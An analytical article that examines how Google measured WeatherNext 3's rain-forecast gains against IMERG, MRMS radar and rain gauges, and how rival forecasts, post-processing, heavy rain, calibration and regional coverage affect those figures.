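A gauge collects rain directly, so the amount doesn't have to be inferred from a radar echo or a cloud, but the reading can still be wrong. *Quality Control of 11-Year Hourly Rain Gauge Data Over CONUS* (Qi, 2015) lists errors in automated gauges, including clogging by debris or frozen precipitation, evaporation, signal failure and sensors that count the same water twice. In strong wind, some of the rain or snow blows past the opening.

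Correcting for this loss is difficult too. NASA raises the gauge totals it uses in IMERG to make up for it, but Huffman and colleagues report that the standard correction was too large at high latitudes. For version 7, they replaced that correction in Europe and Asia north of 45°N.

Gauges are also unevenly spread. The gauge data in the PARDIG tests included few tropical stations, and Google's data for the forecast test came from the same provider, so the average mostly describes forecasts outside the tropics.

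The table shows how the three tests differ.

| | IMERG | MRMS | Rain gauges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest reduction in CRPS | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Region | Whole globe | Contiguous United States | Mostly outside the tropics |
| Area behind each value | About 10 × 10 km | About 1 × 1 km | A single point |
| Rain total | 6 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Direct training target for WeatherNext 3 | Yes | No | No |

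### What WeatherNext 3 could learn from IMERG

The version of WeatherNext 3 in these tests was not trained on data from 2024, but like Laxmi, it could still learn IMERG's systematic errors because they recur from year to year. Rasp and colleagues acknowledge that IMERG is not an independent reference for their model.

A model that learns such errors can even score better than one with a more accurate forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that snow equal to 4 mm of water falls and IMERG records only 1 mm. A physics-based model that correctly forecasts 4 mm has an error of 3 mm against IMERG. A model that has learned IMERG's shortfall forecasts 1 mm and gets a perfect score, although its forecast is 3 mm too low. ENS and WeatherNext 2 could not have learned this shortfall.

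The choice of record can change which of WeatherNext 3's own outputs looks better. The IMERG output does better than the PARDIG output against IMERG but worse against MRMS, so a lower error against IMERG doesn't necessarily mean a better forecast. In a six-week test of the current version in summer 2026, the PARDIG output again did better against MRMS, and the two outputs were about equal against gauges.

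The 60% is probably for the PARDIG output, which Rasp and colleagues name just before they give the three percentages. Google didn't train that output to match IMERG, but Rasp and colleagues warn that IMERG could have influenced it indirectly, because Google trained the whole network on both records at once.

IMERG and PARDIG also both rely on the Core Observatory's rain rates. Those rates cause IMERG to show too little snow, and PARDIG may show too little for a similar reason. A PARDIG forecast with too little snow could therefore agree with IMERG because both are wrong. IMERG's monthly gauge adjustment should reduce this problem where there are enough gauges.

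Imitation is unlikely to explain the whole 60%, because the older forecasts put rain over too much of the globe, a fault that satellite-based training can correct. In an average hour from 2016 to 2023, the first hours of HRES forecasts had at least 0.1 mm of rain over 16.9% of the globe, compared with 10.2% for IMERG. Even if HRES had placed its rain as well as possible, about 40% of its wet area would have been dry in IMERG.

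Ground radar confirms much of this excess. Based on results from Shalev and colleagues, HRES showed at least 0.2 mm of rain in an hour over 40% more often than radar in both the United States and Europe, and about 17% more often in Japan. IMERG was within 10% of the radar in all three regions. HRES and IMERG both have 10 km grids, so grid size can't explain the difference. ENS uses the same kind of physics-based model as HRES, so it probably has a similar excess of light rain. A new model that avoids this false light rain is a real improvement.

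IMERG may also have changed slightly between the training years and the test year. The Core Observatory moved to a higher orbit in November 2023, and Huffman and colleagues report an apparent jump in its rain data that also affects IMERG. When the Core Observatory's predecessor moved to a higher orbit in 2001, the rain rates it measured in the tropics fell by about 6% over the oceans and 4% over land. If IMERG's errors in 2024 differed from those in the training data, WeatherNext 3 would have gained a little less from learning the earlier errors.

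The other two tests are much closer to independent. WeatherNext 3 learned temperature and humidity from weather stations, but its training targets included no rain gauges or ground radar. Gauge data reached it only through IMERG's monthly adjustment. This makes the gains of up to 30% and 10% better evidence that its forecasts improved. However, the two tests partly overlap because MRMS also uses gauges.

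### Why gauges may understate a gain

WeatherNext 3 forecasts rain for grid cells about 10 km wide, and Rasp and colleagues interpolated between cells to get a value for each gauge. Suppose 4 mm falls on one half of a cell and none on the other. A gauge will record either 4 mm or nothing, depending on where it stands. If every ensemble member correctly forecasts the cell's average of 2 mm, the CRPS at the gauge is 2 mm. A model that allowed for uneven rain could forecast 4 mm in half its members and none in the rest, but its CRPS would still be 1 mm. To do better, it would have to predict which half of the cell would get the rain.

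Errors that no model can remove make percentage gains smaller. Suppose that an old model has an average error of 0.2 mm and a new one has 0.1 mm, which is a gain of 50%. If differences between the gauge and the grid cell add a fixed 0.8 mm to both, the errors become 1.0 and 0.9 mm, and the gain is only 10%. The new model is still better by the same 0.1 mm. In general,

measured gain = gain without the fixed error × (1 − fixed error ÷ old model's total error)

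In this example, that is 50% × (1 − 0.8) = 10%.

Real CRPS values don't add up this neatly, so the formula gives only a rough idea of how much the fixed error could explain. If the gain without it were 60% in all three tests, the fixed error would have to make up half of the older forecast's total error against MRMS and about 83% against gauges. That 83% seems high for 24-hour totals, because local differences partly even out over a day. The fixed error therefore probably explains only part of the gap between 60% and 10%.

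MRMS has a milder form of the same problem. To save computing, Rasp and colleagues used only about one in 25 of its pixels, each much smaller than a WeatherNext 3 grid cell. IMERG's cells are about as large as the model's, and morphing smooths its rainfall estimates further. So the larger the area each value in a record represents, the larger the gain.

Random measurement errors also reduce the measured gain. No weather model can forecast a clogged gauge or a random error in IMERG. A flawed record therefore makes a new model look better mainly when the flaws are regular enough to learn and only the new model has learned them.

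Results for wind and temperature suggest that the fixed error differs widely between variables. Measured against weather stations, WeatherNext 3's CRPS for wind was only about 5% lower than WeatherNext 2's at early lead times. According to the paper, noisy wind measurements make the error high from the start. For temperature, CRPS was up to 30% lower, even at stations that the researchers had kept out of training. Temperature varies more smoothly than rain, and the model learned it from other stations and accounted for local elevation. Training on rain gauges might likewise remove some of the error that remains for rain.

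### Different totals, times and places

The three percentages are not directly comparable, because the main gauge comparison uses 24-hour totals and the other two use 6-hour totals. If 8 mm falls between 18:00 and midnight but a model forecasts it between noon and 18:00, the forecast is wrong by 8 mm in each of two 6-hour periods, yet its total for the day is exactly right. If the older forecasts often put rain at the wrong time of day, as ERA5 does, the gauge comparison does not show this error, which WeatherNext 3 may have partly corrected.

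"Early lead times" can also refer to different periods in different tests. The first 6-hour total is nearly a reconstruction, because satellite images cover most of the period, while the first 24-hour total includes another 18 hours without images. If the 60% comes from the first 6 hours, it was measured on an easier task than the 10% was.

Rasp and colleagues also scored 6-hour totals at gauges, using the Brier score. WeatherNext 3 did better than both WeatherNext 2 and ENS at thresholds of 0.2, 1 and 4 mm, at every lead time and against all three records. This is good evidence that WeatherNext 3 improves forecasts of light and moderate rain, even at a single point.

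Geography may also widen the gap. Only the IMERG test covers the whole tropics and the oceans, and ERA5's rain errors are largest in the tropics, so a model with better training data has more to correct there. Scoring the same 6-hour forecasts against all three records at the same places in the United States would give a clearer comparison, but the researchers don't report doing this.

How relevant the 60% and 10% gains are depends on what the forecast is for. Someone forecasting floods needs the total over a river basin, so a test over larger areas is more relevant. When Rasp and colleagues averaged the rain over such areas, WeatherNext 3 still beat ENS, though they again used IMERG as the reference. Someone waiting for a bus needs a forecast for a single point, where even a very good forecast will sometimes miss a shower. The gauge test is closer to that person's experience, but the 10%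 gain is for a whole day's rain, and they want to know about the next hour.

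## The rival forecasts and how far ahead WeatherNext 3 came

The size of a gain depends as much on the rival forecast as on the rainfall record. Google compared WeatherNext 3's rain forecasts with those of WeatherNext 2 and ENS for all of 2024. For a second comparison, over six weeks in summer 2026, it added AIFS ENS, ECMWF's AI ensemble. None of these rivals was trained on measured rain. Google also scored the rivals' raw rain forecasts, without the statistical correction that many weather services apply before using them.

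### WeatherNext 2 in the 2024 test

For this test, Rasp and colleagues used versions of both Google models whose training data stopped at the end of 2023, so neither had been trained on the weather of 2024. The main CRPS results come from about 730 runs, two a day, while the Brier scores also include the runs at 06:00 and 18:00.

WeatherNext 2 learned the drizzle in analysis rain, and it also has a coarser grid, at about 25 km. The researchers interpolated its forecasts to the finer grid of the reference data, and this interpolation spreads rain over a wider area. Suppose one cell has 5 mm of rain and the cells on either side have none. Linear interpolation gives 5 mm at the centre of the wet cell, 3 mm at 10 km from the centre and 1 mm at 20 km. Along that line, the forecast has more than 0.2 mm over about 48 km instead of 25 km.

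This isn't necessarily unfair to WeatherNext 2. For temperature at weather stations, the researchers found that using the nearest grid point instead of interpolating made the results worse, especially for coarse forecasts. Interpolation may also help a coarse rain forecast, because a smooth forecast avoids some of the penalty for putting a shower in the wrong place. The handicap comes from the coarse grid, which also limited people who used WeatherNext 2. But part of WeatherNext 3's gain may come from drawing the edges of rain areas more finely, which is a smaller achievement than predicting the weather better.

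### ENS in the 2024 test

ENS has the same 10 km grid as WeatherNext 3, so it doesn't share this handicap. Using only 48 of its members makes little difference, because the fair CRPS corrects for ensemble size. The researchers found that one of their two archives stores ENS forecasts at reduced resolution, which slightly raised some of ENS's errors, but the rain forecasts came from the other archive.

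The age of the forecasts matters more. ECMWF upgraded ENS in November 2024 and again in May 2026. For more than ten months of the test year, WeatherNext 3 was therefore compared with a version of ENS that was two upgrades out of date by the time Google announced its results.

ENS is also weakest in the first few hours of a forecast. The analysis that a physics-based model starts from never quite fits the model's equations, so the model's simulated clouds and rain take some hours to settle, which is called spin-up. Six hours into the forecast, ENS's members were far too similar to one another, and Rasp and colleagues suspect that spin-up is the cause. This lack of spread raises ENS's CRPS, so WeatherNext 3's gain over ENS at 6 hours is larger than it would be against a settled forecast. WeatherNext 3 also has satellite images from most of that period, while both rivals start from an analysis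 alone.

### What is left a day ahead

For some variables in the analysis, WeatherNext 3 did worse than WeatherNext 2 at 6 hours and occasionally at 12. Rasp and colleagues say this has little practical effect because of the delay of about 7 hours. That is a good argument, but it applies equally to any gain in rain forecasts at 6 hours.

With that delay, the run that starts at 00:00 reaches users at about 07:00. By then the period from 06:00 to 12:00 has already begun, so the first complete 6-hour total users can plan around is for 12:00 to 18:00, at a lead time of 18 hours. Someone planning a full day ahead needs lead times of more than 30 hours.

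The paper gives no figure for the gain in CRPS at such lead times, only percentages for early ones. The researchers plot CRPS for rain against lead time but publish no table of the values, so readers could only roughly estimate the gain from the chart.

The published maximums still limit the gain a day or more ahead. If they are the largest gains at any lead time, that gain can't exceed 30% against MRMS or 10% against rain gauges. A 50% lower CRPS a day ahead is possible only against IMERG, the third rainfall record.

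Laxmi, a model Schmitt and colleagues trained on IMERG, provides a rough comparison. Its CRPS for 24-hour rain one day ahead was about 20% lower than that of ENS, with both scored against IMERG. WeatherNext 3's gain may well be larger because it has a finer grid and Google scored it on 6-hour totals, for which errors in the timing of rain count more. Still, a 50% gain would be two and a half times that of Laxmi, which had much the same advantage in training data.

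WeatherNext 3 had better Brier scores than both rivals for light and moderate rain at every lead time, so some of its advantage lasts at longer lead times. This is probably partly because the rivals persistently forecast drizzle on dry days.

### The live test against AIFS ENS

AIFS ENS is a stronger rival. ECMWF (2025) reported that the first version, which went into operation in July 2025, beat physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20% for surface temperature. ECMWF replaced it with version 2 on 12 May 2026. The new version produces 51 forecasts, each 15 days long, four times a day, according to ECMWF's model card, *AIFS ENS v2*. Its grid cells are about 31 km wide and its time steps are six hours long.

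ECMWF trained version 2 on ERA5 and then on operational analyses from 2018 to 2024. It could not have been compared fairly in the 2024 test because its training data included that year's weather. ECMWF used no observations directly in the training, so the rain data used to train AIFS ENS, like that used for WeatherNext 2, came from a physics-based model.

The first version sometimes produced tiny amounts of false rain. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that version 2 reduces this problem by keeping its output within physical limits, for example by ruling out negative rain. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* also lists forecasts of less than about 0.1 mm of rain in six hours in deserts, without a plausible physical cause. These amounts are most noticeable in ten-day totals.

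Rasp and colleagues ran the live test from 1 July to 11 August 2026, using the forecasts that each system actually produced. They trained this version of WeatherNext 3 on data up to 30 June. NASA's final version of IMERG was not available for the test period, so they scored the rain forecasts only against MRMS and rain gauges. This avoids the main weakness of the 60% figure, which comes from scoring WeatherNext 3 against IMERG, a record it had learned to predict.

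Scored against MRMS, WeatherNext 3's PARDIG output had the lowest CRPS "by some margin". Scored against gauges, its PARDIG and IMERG outputs were about equal, both well ahead of AIFS ENS, which did well compared with WeatherNext 2 and ENS. WeatherNext 3 therefore beat the best of its three rivals when scored against measurements that played no direct part in its training, which is good evidence that its rain forecasts are better.

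The researchers say WeatherNext 3's errors were roughly 10% lower than those of AIFS ENS for conditions higher in the atmosphere during the first week of the forecast, but they give no percentage for rain, so it is unclear how much better its rain forecasts were. They also warn that six weeks is a small sample, that the rain results are noisy, especially for MRMS because it covers only the United States, and that readers shouldn't make too much of small differences.

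With two runs a day, the test includes at most 84 forecasts. They are worth less as evidence than 84 independent cases, because forecasts that start 12 hours apart cover mostly the same weather. The test also includes no northern winter, so it provides little information about snow or the broad bands of rain that winter storms bring to Europe and North America.

### How ECMWF's upgrade affected the live test

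On the day ECMWF introduced AIFS ENS v2, it also upgraded its physics-based system to Cycle 50r1. The upgrade changed the analyses that all the AI models in the test start from. A model trained on older analyses can lose accuracy after such a change. Clare and colleagues found that the previous AIFS's errors in near-ground temperature rose by up to 20% when it started from the new analyses.

ECMWF and Google both trained their latest models partly on experimental data from the new cycle. Rasp and colleagues confirm that WeatherNext 2's training data didn't include any of it. They give the end date of that training data as 2024 in one passage and 2025 in another, but both dates fall before the upgrade. WeatherNext 2 may therefore have done worse in the live test than it would have a few months earlier, though nobody has reported how the upgrade affected its rain forecasts.

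The upgrade should have helped ENS, because one of its main changes, according to ECMWF, was a better representation of rain from showers and thunderstorms. But the live test used free ENS data on a 25 km grid instead of the 10 km grid used in the 2024 test, so the ENS forecasts lost some detail.

| Rival | Test | Grid of the data used | Where its rain comes from | Main handicap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
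| WeatherNext 2 | 2024 | About 25 km | Learned from analyses | Coarse grid |
| ENS | 2024 | About 10 km | Physics-based model | Unsettled in the first hours |
| WeatherNext 2 | Live, 2026 | About 25 km | Learned from analyses | No training on the new analyses |
| ENS | Live, 2026 | About 25 km | Upgraded physics-based model | Coarser data than in 2024 |
| AIFS ENS v2 | Live, 2026 | About 25 km, from a 31 km model grid | Learned from analyses | Coarse grid |

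### The missing rival

Meteorologists have known for decades that raw forecasts contain recurring errors. In statistical correction, or post-processing, they compare past forecasts with measurements to find the typical errors, then adjust new forecasts for them. For example, if a model forecasts drizzle on many days that stay dry, the correction removes most of the drizzle.

Training WeatherNext 3 on IMERG and PARDIG has a similar effect, because the model learns to predict estimates based on measured rain. The fairest rival would therefore be an ENS or AIFS ENS forecast also corrected towards measured rain, which Google's tests don't include.

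ECMWF itself produces such a forecast from ENS with a system called ecPoint, which estimates what a rain gauge at a random point in a grid cell would record. ECMWF's *Point Rainfall (from "ecPoint")* illustrates the need for this with a July 2018 storm in Northern Ireland. One ENS cell averaged about 17 mm in 12 hours, but amounts within it ranged from about 2 to 60 mm. Even a perfect forecast of the average would not have indicated the flash floods that followed.

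To calibrate the system, ECMWF compares a year of short-range forecasts with gauge readings and sorts the cases by type of weather. It defines the types by five quantities, including the wind, the total rain forecast and the share from showers. The first version, from 2019, had 214 types, each with its own typical error and pattern of variation within a cell. Slow-moving showers, for instance, soak some places and leave others dry, while a weather front spreads its rain more evenly.

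ecPoint then identifies the type of weather in each cell for each ENS member and turns the member's single rain amount into 100 possible gauge readings. The 51 members together give 5,100 values per cell, which ecPoint condenses into 99 percentiles. Because the calibration pools similar weather from around the world, it also works in places without gauges.

In a year of global tests, ecPoint forecast dry weather at almost exactly the right frequency, while raw ENS forecast it too rarely. For more than 50 mm of rain in 12 hours, ecPoint's forecasts ten days ahead were as good as raw ENS's forecasts one or two days ahead at distinguishing places with such rain from places without it. *Does a multivariate approach enhance univariate grid-to-point post-processed rainfall forecasts* also found that ecPoint predicted dry and extremely wet conditions earlier and more accurately than raw ENS.

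The floods near Valencia on 29 October 2024 fell within Google's test year. A gauge at Chiva recorded 348 mm in 12 hours, while the city of Valencia had 1 mm. In the forecasts that ECMWF compared, raw ENS gave no chance of more than 300 mm in 12 hours anywhere. The ecPoint forecasts gave some chance of it and were more consistent from one run to the next.

ecPoint can't repair every fault. If all ENS members are dry, its forecast is dry too. It doesn't correct showers that ENS forecasts at the wrong time of day, and ECMWF advises forecasters to use the raw ensemble near tropical cyclones. But it corrects false light rain, the very error for which WeatherNext 3's gains in the Brier score were largest.

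ecPoint would have been hard to include in the 2024 test because it gave only 12-hour totals at the time, while Google scored totals for 6 and 24 hours. Hewson reports in *Point Rainfall Update* that ECMWF has since added 6-hour and 24-hour totals and now archives them, which makes a direct comparison much easier. He also finds that ecPoint still improves on the raw forecasts of the upgraded ENS in almost all situations.

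### ENS corrected towards IMERG

ecPoint is the natural rival for the gauge test. For the test against IMERG, the natural rival is an ENS forecast corrected towards IMERG, and researchers have built one for East Africa. Cooper, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa*, scored it from June 2023 to June 2024, using the final version of IMERG as both the training target and the reference data. Like WeatherNext 3, it could therefore learn IMERG's errors as well as the actual rain.

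They first compared raw ENS with climatology. For each place and date, they collected 651 past IMERG amounts from the same time of year and treated them as an ensemble. Averaged over the region, raw ENS scored worse than climatology (a higher CRPS) after less than a day for 6-hour totals and after two to three days for 24-hour totals.

The researchers then corrected ENS in several ways. The simplest, quantile mapping, matches amounts that occur equally often. If ENS forecasts 4 mm an hour as often as IMERG records 6 mm an hour, the method changes every ENS forecast of 4 mm to 6 mm. This brought the CRPS of ENS close to that of climatology or below it.

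A second method, isotonic distributional regression, estimates the range of amounts that IMERG tends to record after a given forecast. It assumes only that a wetter forecast never makes heavy rain less likely. The third method uses two neural networks. One produces rain maps from the ENS forecast, and the other is trained to distinguish them from IMERG's, which pushes the first to make more realistic maps. With either of these methods, ENS did better than climatology for all seven days of the test, even for 6-hour totals.

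The neural-network version of this correction produces 1,000 ensemble members for seven lead times in under half an hour on an ordinary desktop computer, and forecasters in the region use it every day. But it offered little or no improvement in the driest areas, and it underestimated rain above about 80 mm a day even more than raw ENS did.

These results matter for Google's 60% figure, which comes from a global test of 6-hour rain totals against IMERG, with rival forecasts left uncorrected. If raw ENS is also worse than climatology in other parts of the tropics, a new model can beat it there by a wide margin without predicting the day's weather especially well. Comparing WeatherNext 3's rain forecasts with climatology would help to settle this, but Rasp and colleagues don't report that comparison.

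Cooper and colleagues also corrected the forecasts of two AI models, GraphCast and FuXi. After correction, both were about as accurate as ENS. GraphCast was slightly ahead on average over the region, while ENS with the neural-network correction did better in the densely populated parts of Kenya, Ethiopia and Uganda. Much of the difference between the raw forecasts evidently came from recurring errors that a correction could remove. The same can be true of wind forecasts. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), raw ENS had a much lower CRPS for wind speed than AIFS, but statistical correction drastically changed that comparison.

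### How much of the gain a correction could remove

Suppose that WeatherNext 3's CRPS is lower than that of raw ENS by a fraction g, and that a correction lowers the CRPS of ENS by a fraction c. WeatherNext 3's gain over the corrected forecast is then

gain = 1 − (1 − g) ÷ (1 − c)

Nobody has published a value of c for ENS in Google's three tests. For a different ensemble, *Distributional Regression U-Nets for the Postprocessing of Precipitation Ensemble Forecasts* (2024) reports that two neural-network corrections each lowered CRPS for rain by about 24%. The table shows the formula's results for that value and for a smaller one, 10%.

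| Gain over the raw forecast | Gain if correction lowers the rival's CRPS by 10% | Gain if it lowers it by 24% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 47% |
| 50% | 44% | 34% |
| 30% | 22% | 8% |
| 10% | 0% | −18% |

Correcting the rival forecast would shrink the large gains but not eliminate them. Against gauges, where WeatherNext 3's gain is only 10%, any correction that lowered the rival's CRPS by more than 10% would put the rival ahead. That is plausible because ecPoint-style corrections account for differences within a grid cell, while WeatherNext 3's rain outputs don't. These figures show only how sensitive the result is, since the actual effect of a correction would depend on the region, the lead time and the rainfall record.

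The correction method behind ecPoint might also bring WeatherNext 3's rain forecasts closer to gauge readings, because they are for grid cells. The most informative test would compare all the forecasts after correcting them in the same way. WeatherNext 3 might still be the most accurate, because removing recurring errors doesn't move a misplaced storm to the right town.

### Google's case for building the correction in

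Rasp and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters have long used statistical correction, but say WeatherNext 3 saves time because it learns directly from observations and so doesn't need a separate calibration stage. Its output can also draw on the network's full internal description of the weather, while a separate correction usually uses only a limited set of forecast variables.

They make this argument about temperature and humidity at weather stations, but much of it should carry over to rain. A single model is easier to run than a forecast followed by a correction, and it works anywhere on the globe. Those advantages may be reason enough to prefer it for an app with users in every country.

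A built-in correction is convenient, but to find out whether it also makes forecasts more accurate, Google would have to compare it with a good separate correction. The researchers took a small step towards this for temperature by adjusting the rival forecasts for the difference in height between the model's grid and each station. They describe no similar adjustment for rain, where raw forecasts have much larger recurring errors.

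### Other models that learned from measured rain

Rasp and colleagues say they try to compare WeatherNext 3 with the best existing model for each task. For rain, there were candidates with a similar advantage in training data, such as the version of NeuralGCM trained on IMERG. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (Yuval, Langmore and colleagues, 2024), an early paper on that model, compared it with ENS over 2020. NeuralGCM had a lower CRPS for rain than ENS on all 15 days of the forecast.

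That held for 6-hour and 24-hour totals against IMERG, and for 24-hour totals against the Global Precipitation Climatology Project, which the researchers had not used in training. They averaged all forecasts and records over cells about 280 km wide, so the test ignored most errors in the exact position of rain, and its scores can't be compared with WeatherNext 3's. But if such a coarse model could beat ENS for two weeks, ENS was not very hard to beat on rain, at least over large areas.

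Laxmi is closer to WeatherNext 3, with an ensemble on a 25 km grid. *CSU-PCAST* (2025) describes another ensemble model, trained on IMERG, with a separate output branch for rain. Pfreundschuh and colleagues compared Prithvi-Precip with a physics-based system, GEOS-FP, and an AI model, AIFS. GEOS-FP is the most direct comparison because it is built on the same forecast model as their training data. They consider AIFS a particularly strong benchmark.

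Google's tests include none of the models that learned from measured rain. Scoring Laxmi and WeatherNext 3 on the same days against the same gauges would show how much the new model's satellite images, finer grid and PARDIG data add to what training on IMERG already achieves.

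## What the tests leave out and what outsiders have checked

Google's tests show how well WeatherNext 3 forecasts light and moderate rain on average over large regions. They show much less about downpours or individual countries, and Google ran all of them itself.

### Heavy rain

Rasp and colleagues report Brier scores for thresholds up to 4 mm of rain in six hours, an amount that rarely causes a flood. ECMWF has tested its ecPoint forecasts at 50 mm in 12 hours, about six times as much rain per hour. WeatherNext 3's gains were largest at the lowest threshold, so the published results are strongest for predicting whether it will rain at all.

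The researchers stopped at 4 mm because correct forecasts of heavier rain become too rare to score reliably, and they leave extreme rain to future work. For example, suppose a downpour occurs at some place in one six-hour period out of 1,000. A model that always gives it a 0% chance has a Brier score of 0.001. A far better model gives a 30% chance in one period out of 300 and 0% in all others, and its probabilities are exactly right. Its score is 0.0007, only 0.0003 lower than the first model's. But a year has 1,460 six-hour periods, so a single downpour that a model gave a 0% chance adds about 0.0007 to its score for the year, more than twice the difference between the two models.

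Averaging over many places makes the score steadier, but by less than if each place had independent weather, because one storm brings rain to many neighbouring grid cells at once.

Still, Google could have tested the model on rain above 4 mm, at least against IMERG, which covers nearly the whole globe all year. Schmitt and colleagues scored Laxmi at up to 250 mm in Indian storms, using far fewer forecasts. Loveday and Hertneky published their method for comparing models on extreme rain almost a year before WeatherNext 3 came out. Google's results for heavier rain would have been noisy, but publishing them with a warning would have been more useful than leaving them out.

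CRPS includes heavy rain, but dry and slightly wet places dominate the average, so a model could improve its score a lot without forecasting downpours any better.

Laxmi, which was also trained on IMERG, predicted days with more than 100 mm of rain much too rarely, and WeatherNext 3 may do the same. ENS predicted such days even more rarely, so WeatherNext 3 could be more accurate than ENS on heavy rain and still be unreliable.

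The size of the ensemble is another limit. With 64 members, the smallest nonzero chance a simple count can give is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. If a one-in-1,000 downpour becomes ten times as likely as usual, its chance is 1%. A flood forecaster would want to know about that increase, but often no member will show the downpour.

Google's launch post presents the new training data as a solution for AI forecasts that "miss the boundaries of severe storms entirely". The post also refers readers to their national weather service for severe weather warnings, and in a disclaimer Rasp and colleagues describe WeatherNext as experimental. The published evidence on heavy rain fits that disclaimer better than it fits Google's claim of a solution.

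### Whether a 30% chance means 30%

Forecasters check calibration with a reliability diagram. For each level of probability, they collect the cases in which a model gave roughly that chance of rain and count how often it rained. The table shows the counts for an invented model.

| Forecast chance of more than 1 mm | Number of forecasts | Times it happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
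| 50% | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| 90% | 200 | 150 | 75% |

The diagram plots the last column against the first. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. This model's points all lie below the diagonal, so it rains less often than the model predicts.

Rasp and colleagues interpret points below the diagonal as a sign of overconfidence, meaning that the ensemble's members are too similar to one another. Too much light rain in every member would also put points below the diagonal. If a model's only fault is overconfidence, its points lie above the diagonal at low forecast probabilities. For example, rain might fall on 15% of the days for which it gave a 5% chance. The older forecasts probably have both faults, since they learned or computed too much light rain.

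WeatherNext 3's better calibration against IMERG is valuable because many people use a weather app mainly for the chance of rain. But the published calibration diagram covers only one event, more than 1 mm of rain in six hours, and checks the forecasts only against IMERG. Rasp and colleagues show no such diagram for radar or rain gauges.

A probability that is right for a grid cell can also be wrong for a house inside it. Suppose WeatherNext 3 correctly gives a 60% chance that a cell will average more than 1 mm, and the showers usually wet about half of the cell. The chance for any one house may then be closer to 30%. A diagram based on gauges would show this problem, but one based on IMERG can't, because IMERG's cells are as large as the model's.

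Errors in different places can also cancel out in the diagram. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance of rain equally often in two regions, and it rains after 20% of those forecasts in one region and 60% in the other. The combined frequency is 40%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated, although its forecasts are misleading in both regions.

### Rain over a river basin

A river collects water from its whole basin. Rainfall of 20 mm over 500 square kilometres amounts to 10 million cubic metres of water, and which village got the most often matters little for the river downstream. A flood forecast therefore depends on how likely many places are to be wet at the same time, which scores for separate grid cells don't measure.

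Suppose a weather front is equally likely to bring 20 mm of rain to both halves of a basin or to miss both. In one large ensemble, 50% of the members have 20 mm in both halves and the rest have none. In another, each half of the basin gets 20 mm in 50% of the members, but independently of the other half.

| Ensemble | CRPS for each half of the basin | CRPS for the basin average | Forecast chance of 20 mm over the whole basin |
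|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves wet together | 5 mm | 5 mm | 50% |
| Halves independent | 5 mm | 6.25 mm | 25% |

Both ensembles get the same score when each half of the basin is scored separately, but the one that treats the halves as independent gives only half the true chance of a flood-producing total. Scoring the average over the whole basin reveals the error.

Rasp and colleagues use this idea in their pooled scores. They draw a patch around every grid point, all roughly equal in area. For each ensemble member and for IMERG, they calculate either the average or the highest rainfall in the patch, then compute CRPS from these values. Patches near the poles overlap more because the grid points there are closer together, so the researchers give them less weight. The average matters more for a large river, and the maximum for someone deciding whether a storm anywhere in a county might cause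 flash flooding.

They compared WeatherNext 3's PARDIG output with ENS in this way for six-hour totals and found no systematic loss of skill as the patches grew. This is good evidence that the model places rain realistically over an area, even though most of its output was scored point by point during training.

The size of the advantage over ENS is harder to interpret. Averaging over a large patch removes much of the error from a shower forecast in the wrong cell. It doesn't remove the error from false drizzle, because 0.3 mm too much in every cell is still an average of 0.3 mm too much over the patch. Part of the gain over larger areas may therefore reflect the excess of light rain in ENS, which matters little for floods.

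In its list of limitations, Google says the pooled results are important for flood forecasting. But the patches aren't river basins, six hours is short for a large river, and Google trained WeatherNext 3 partly on IMERG. A direct test would feed the rain forecasts into a river-flow model and compare the result with measured water levels. Google describes no such test in the paper or on that page.

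### Hexagons and sudden jumps

Maps of light rain from individual ensemble members contain faint, unrealistic hexagons that follow the mesh on which the network processes the weather. The hexagons are most obvious in the rain and weather-station outputs, and Rasp and colleagues had already seen them in WeatherNext 2. The paper's example uses a colour scale that stops at 1 mm an hour to make them visible, so it shows a fault in light rain but provides little evidence about storms.

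A member's forecast can also jump from one six-hour block to the next, because the random numbers change. The jumps are large for temperature at weather stations. They occur to some degree in the PARDIG and IMERG rain outputs, but aren't noticeable in the hourly analysis rain.

Both faults are possible because the training penalty hardly checks whether the pieces of a single member fit together.

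Probabilities are less affected because they depend only on how many members are wet, not on which ones. In an extreme, invented case, members 1 to 16 have rain in the last hour of one block, and members 17 to 32 have rain in the first hour of the next. The forecast chance of rain is 25% in both hours, which may be right even though no member has a believable storm. The median is also less affected, because it comes from sorting the members separately for each place and hour. But the hexagons remain visible in the ensemble average, probably because averaging can't remove them when the mesh is in the same position for every member.

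The jumps matter more for totals that span two blocks. If the real storm brings 5 mm in each of the two hours, there should be a 25% chance of 10 mm. In the invented case, 32 members have 5 mm and none has 10 mm, so the ensemble gives no chance of 10 mm. In practice the effect must be much milder, because WeatherNext 3 still beat its rivals on 24-hour totals, which span four blocks, when Google scored them against rain gauges.

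These faults hardly matter to someone checking an app for tomorrow's chance of rain, but they are a bigger problem for engineers who feed individual ensemble members into another model, such as one for floods.

### The regional claim

In the launch post, Google says the largest gains in rain forecasts are "in regions where forecasts have historically been less reliable", but it doesn't name the regions there. Elsewhere in the post, it names Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific as places that have lacked detailed forecasts. However, that passage follows a description of the 5 km temperature and humidity forecasts, which the model learned from weather stations. The rain forecasts use a coarser grid and different training data.

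The paper doesn't break down the rain results by region. The MRMS test covers only the United States, and for the IMERG test Rasp and colleagues combine the whole globe into one score.

The gauge average also provides very little information about the tropics. In the PARDIG tests, fewer than 8% of the gauges lay within 30 degrees of the equator. Suppose the gauges in the forecast test had a similar distribution, the old forecasts had the same average error everywhere, and the gain outside this belt was 10%. If forecasts within the belt didn't improve at all, the overall gain would be about 9%. If they improved by 50%, it would be about 13%. Readers therefore can't reliably tell from a figure of "up to 10%" whether forecasts in the tropics improved greatly or not at all.

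This is a general problem with global averages. *SAFE* (2025) argues that they hide where a model does well or badly, so nobody can tell from the average whether to trust the model in a given location. The paper's tool for evaluating AI weather models divides the Earth into groups of places and scores each group separately.

Google's claim is still plausible, because the older forecasts had the most room for improvement in the tropics. The results of Cooper and colleagues in East Africa and Pfreundschuh and colleagues in Brazil are consistent with this.

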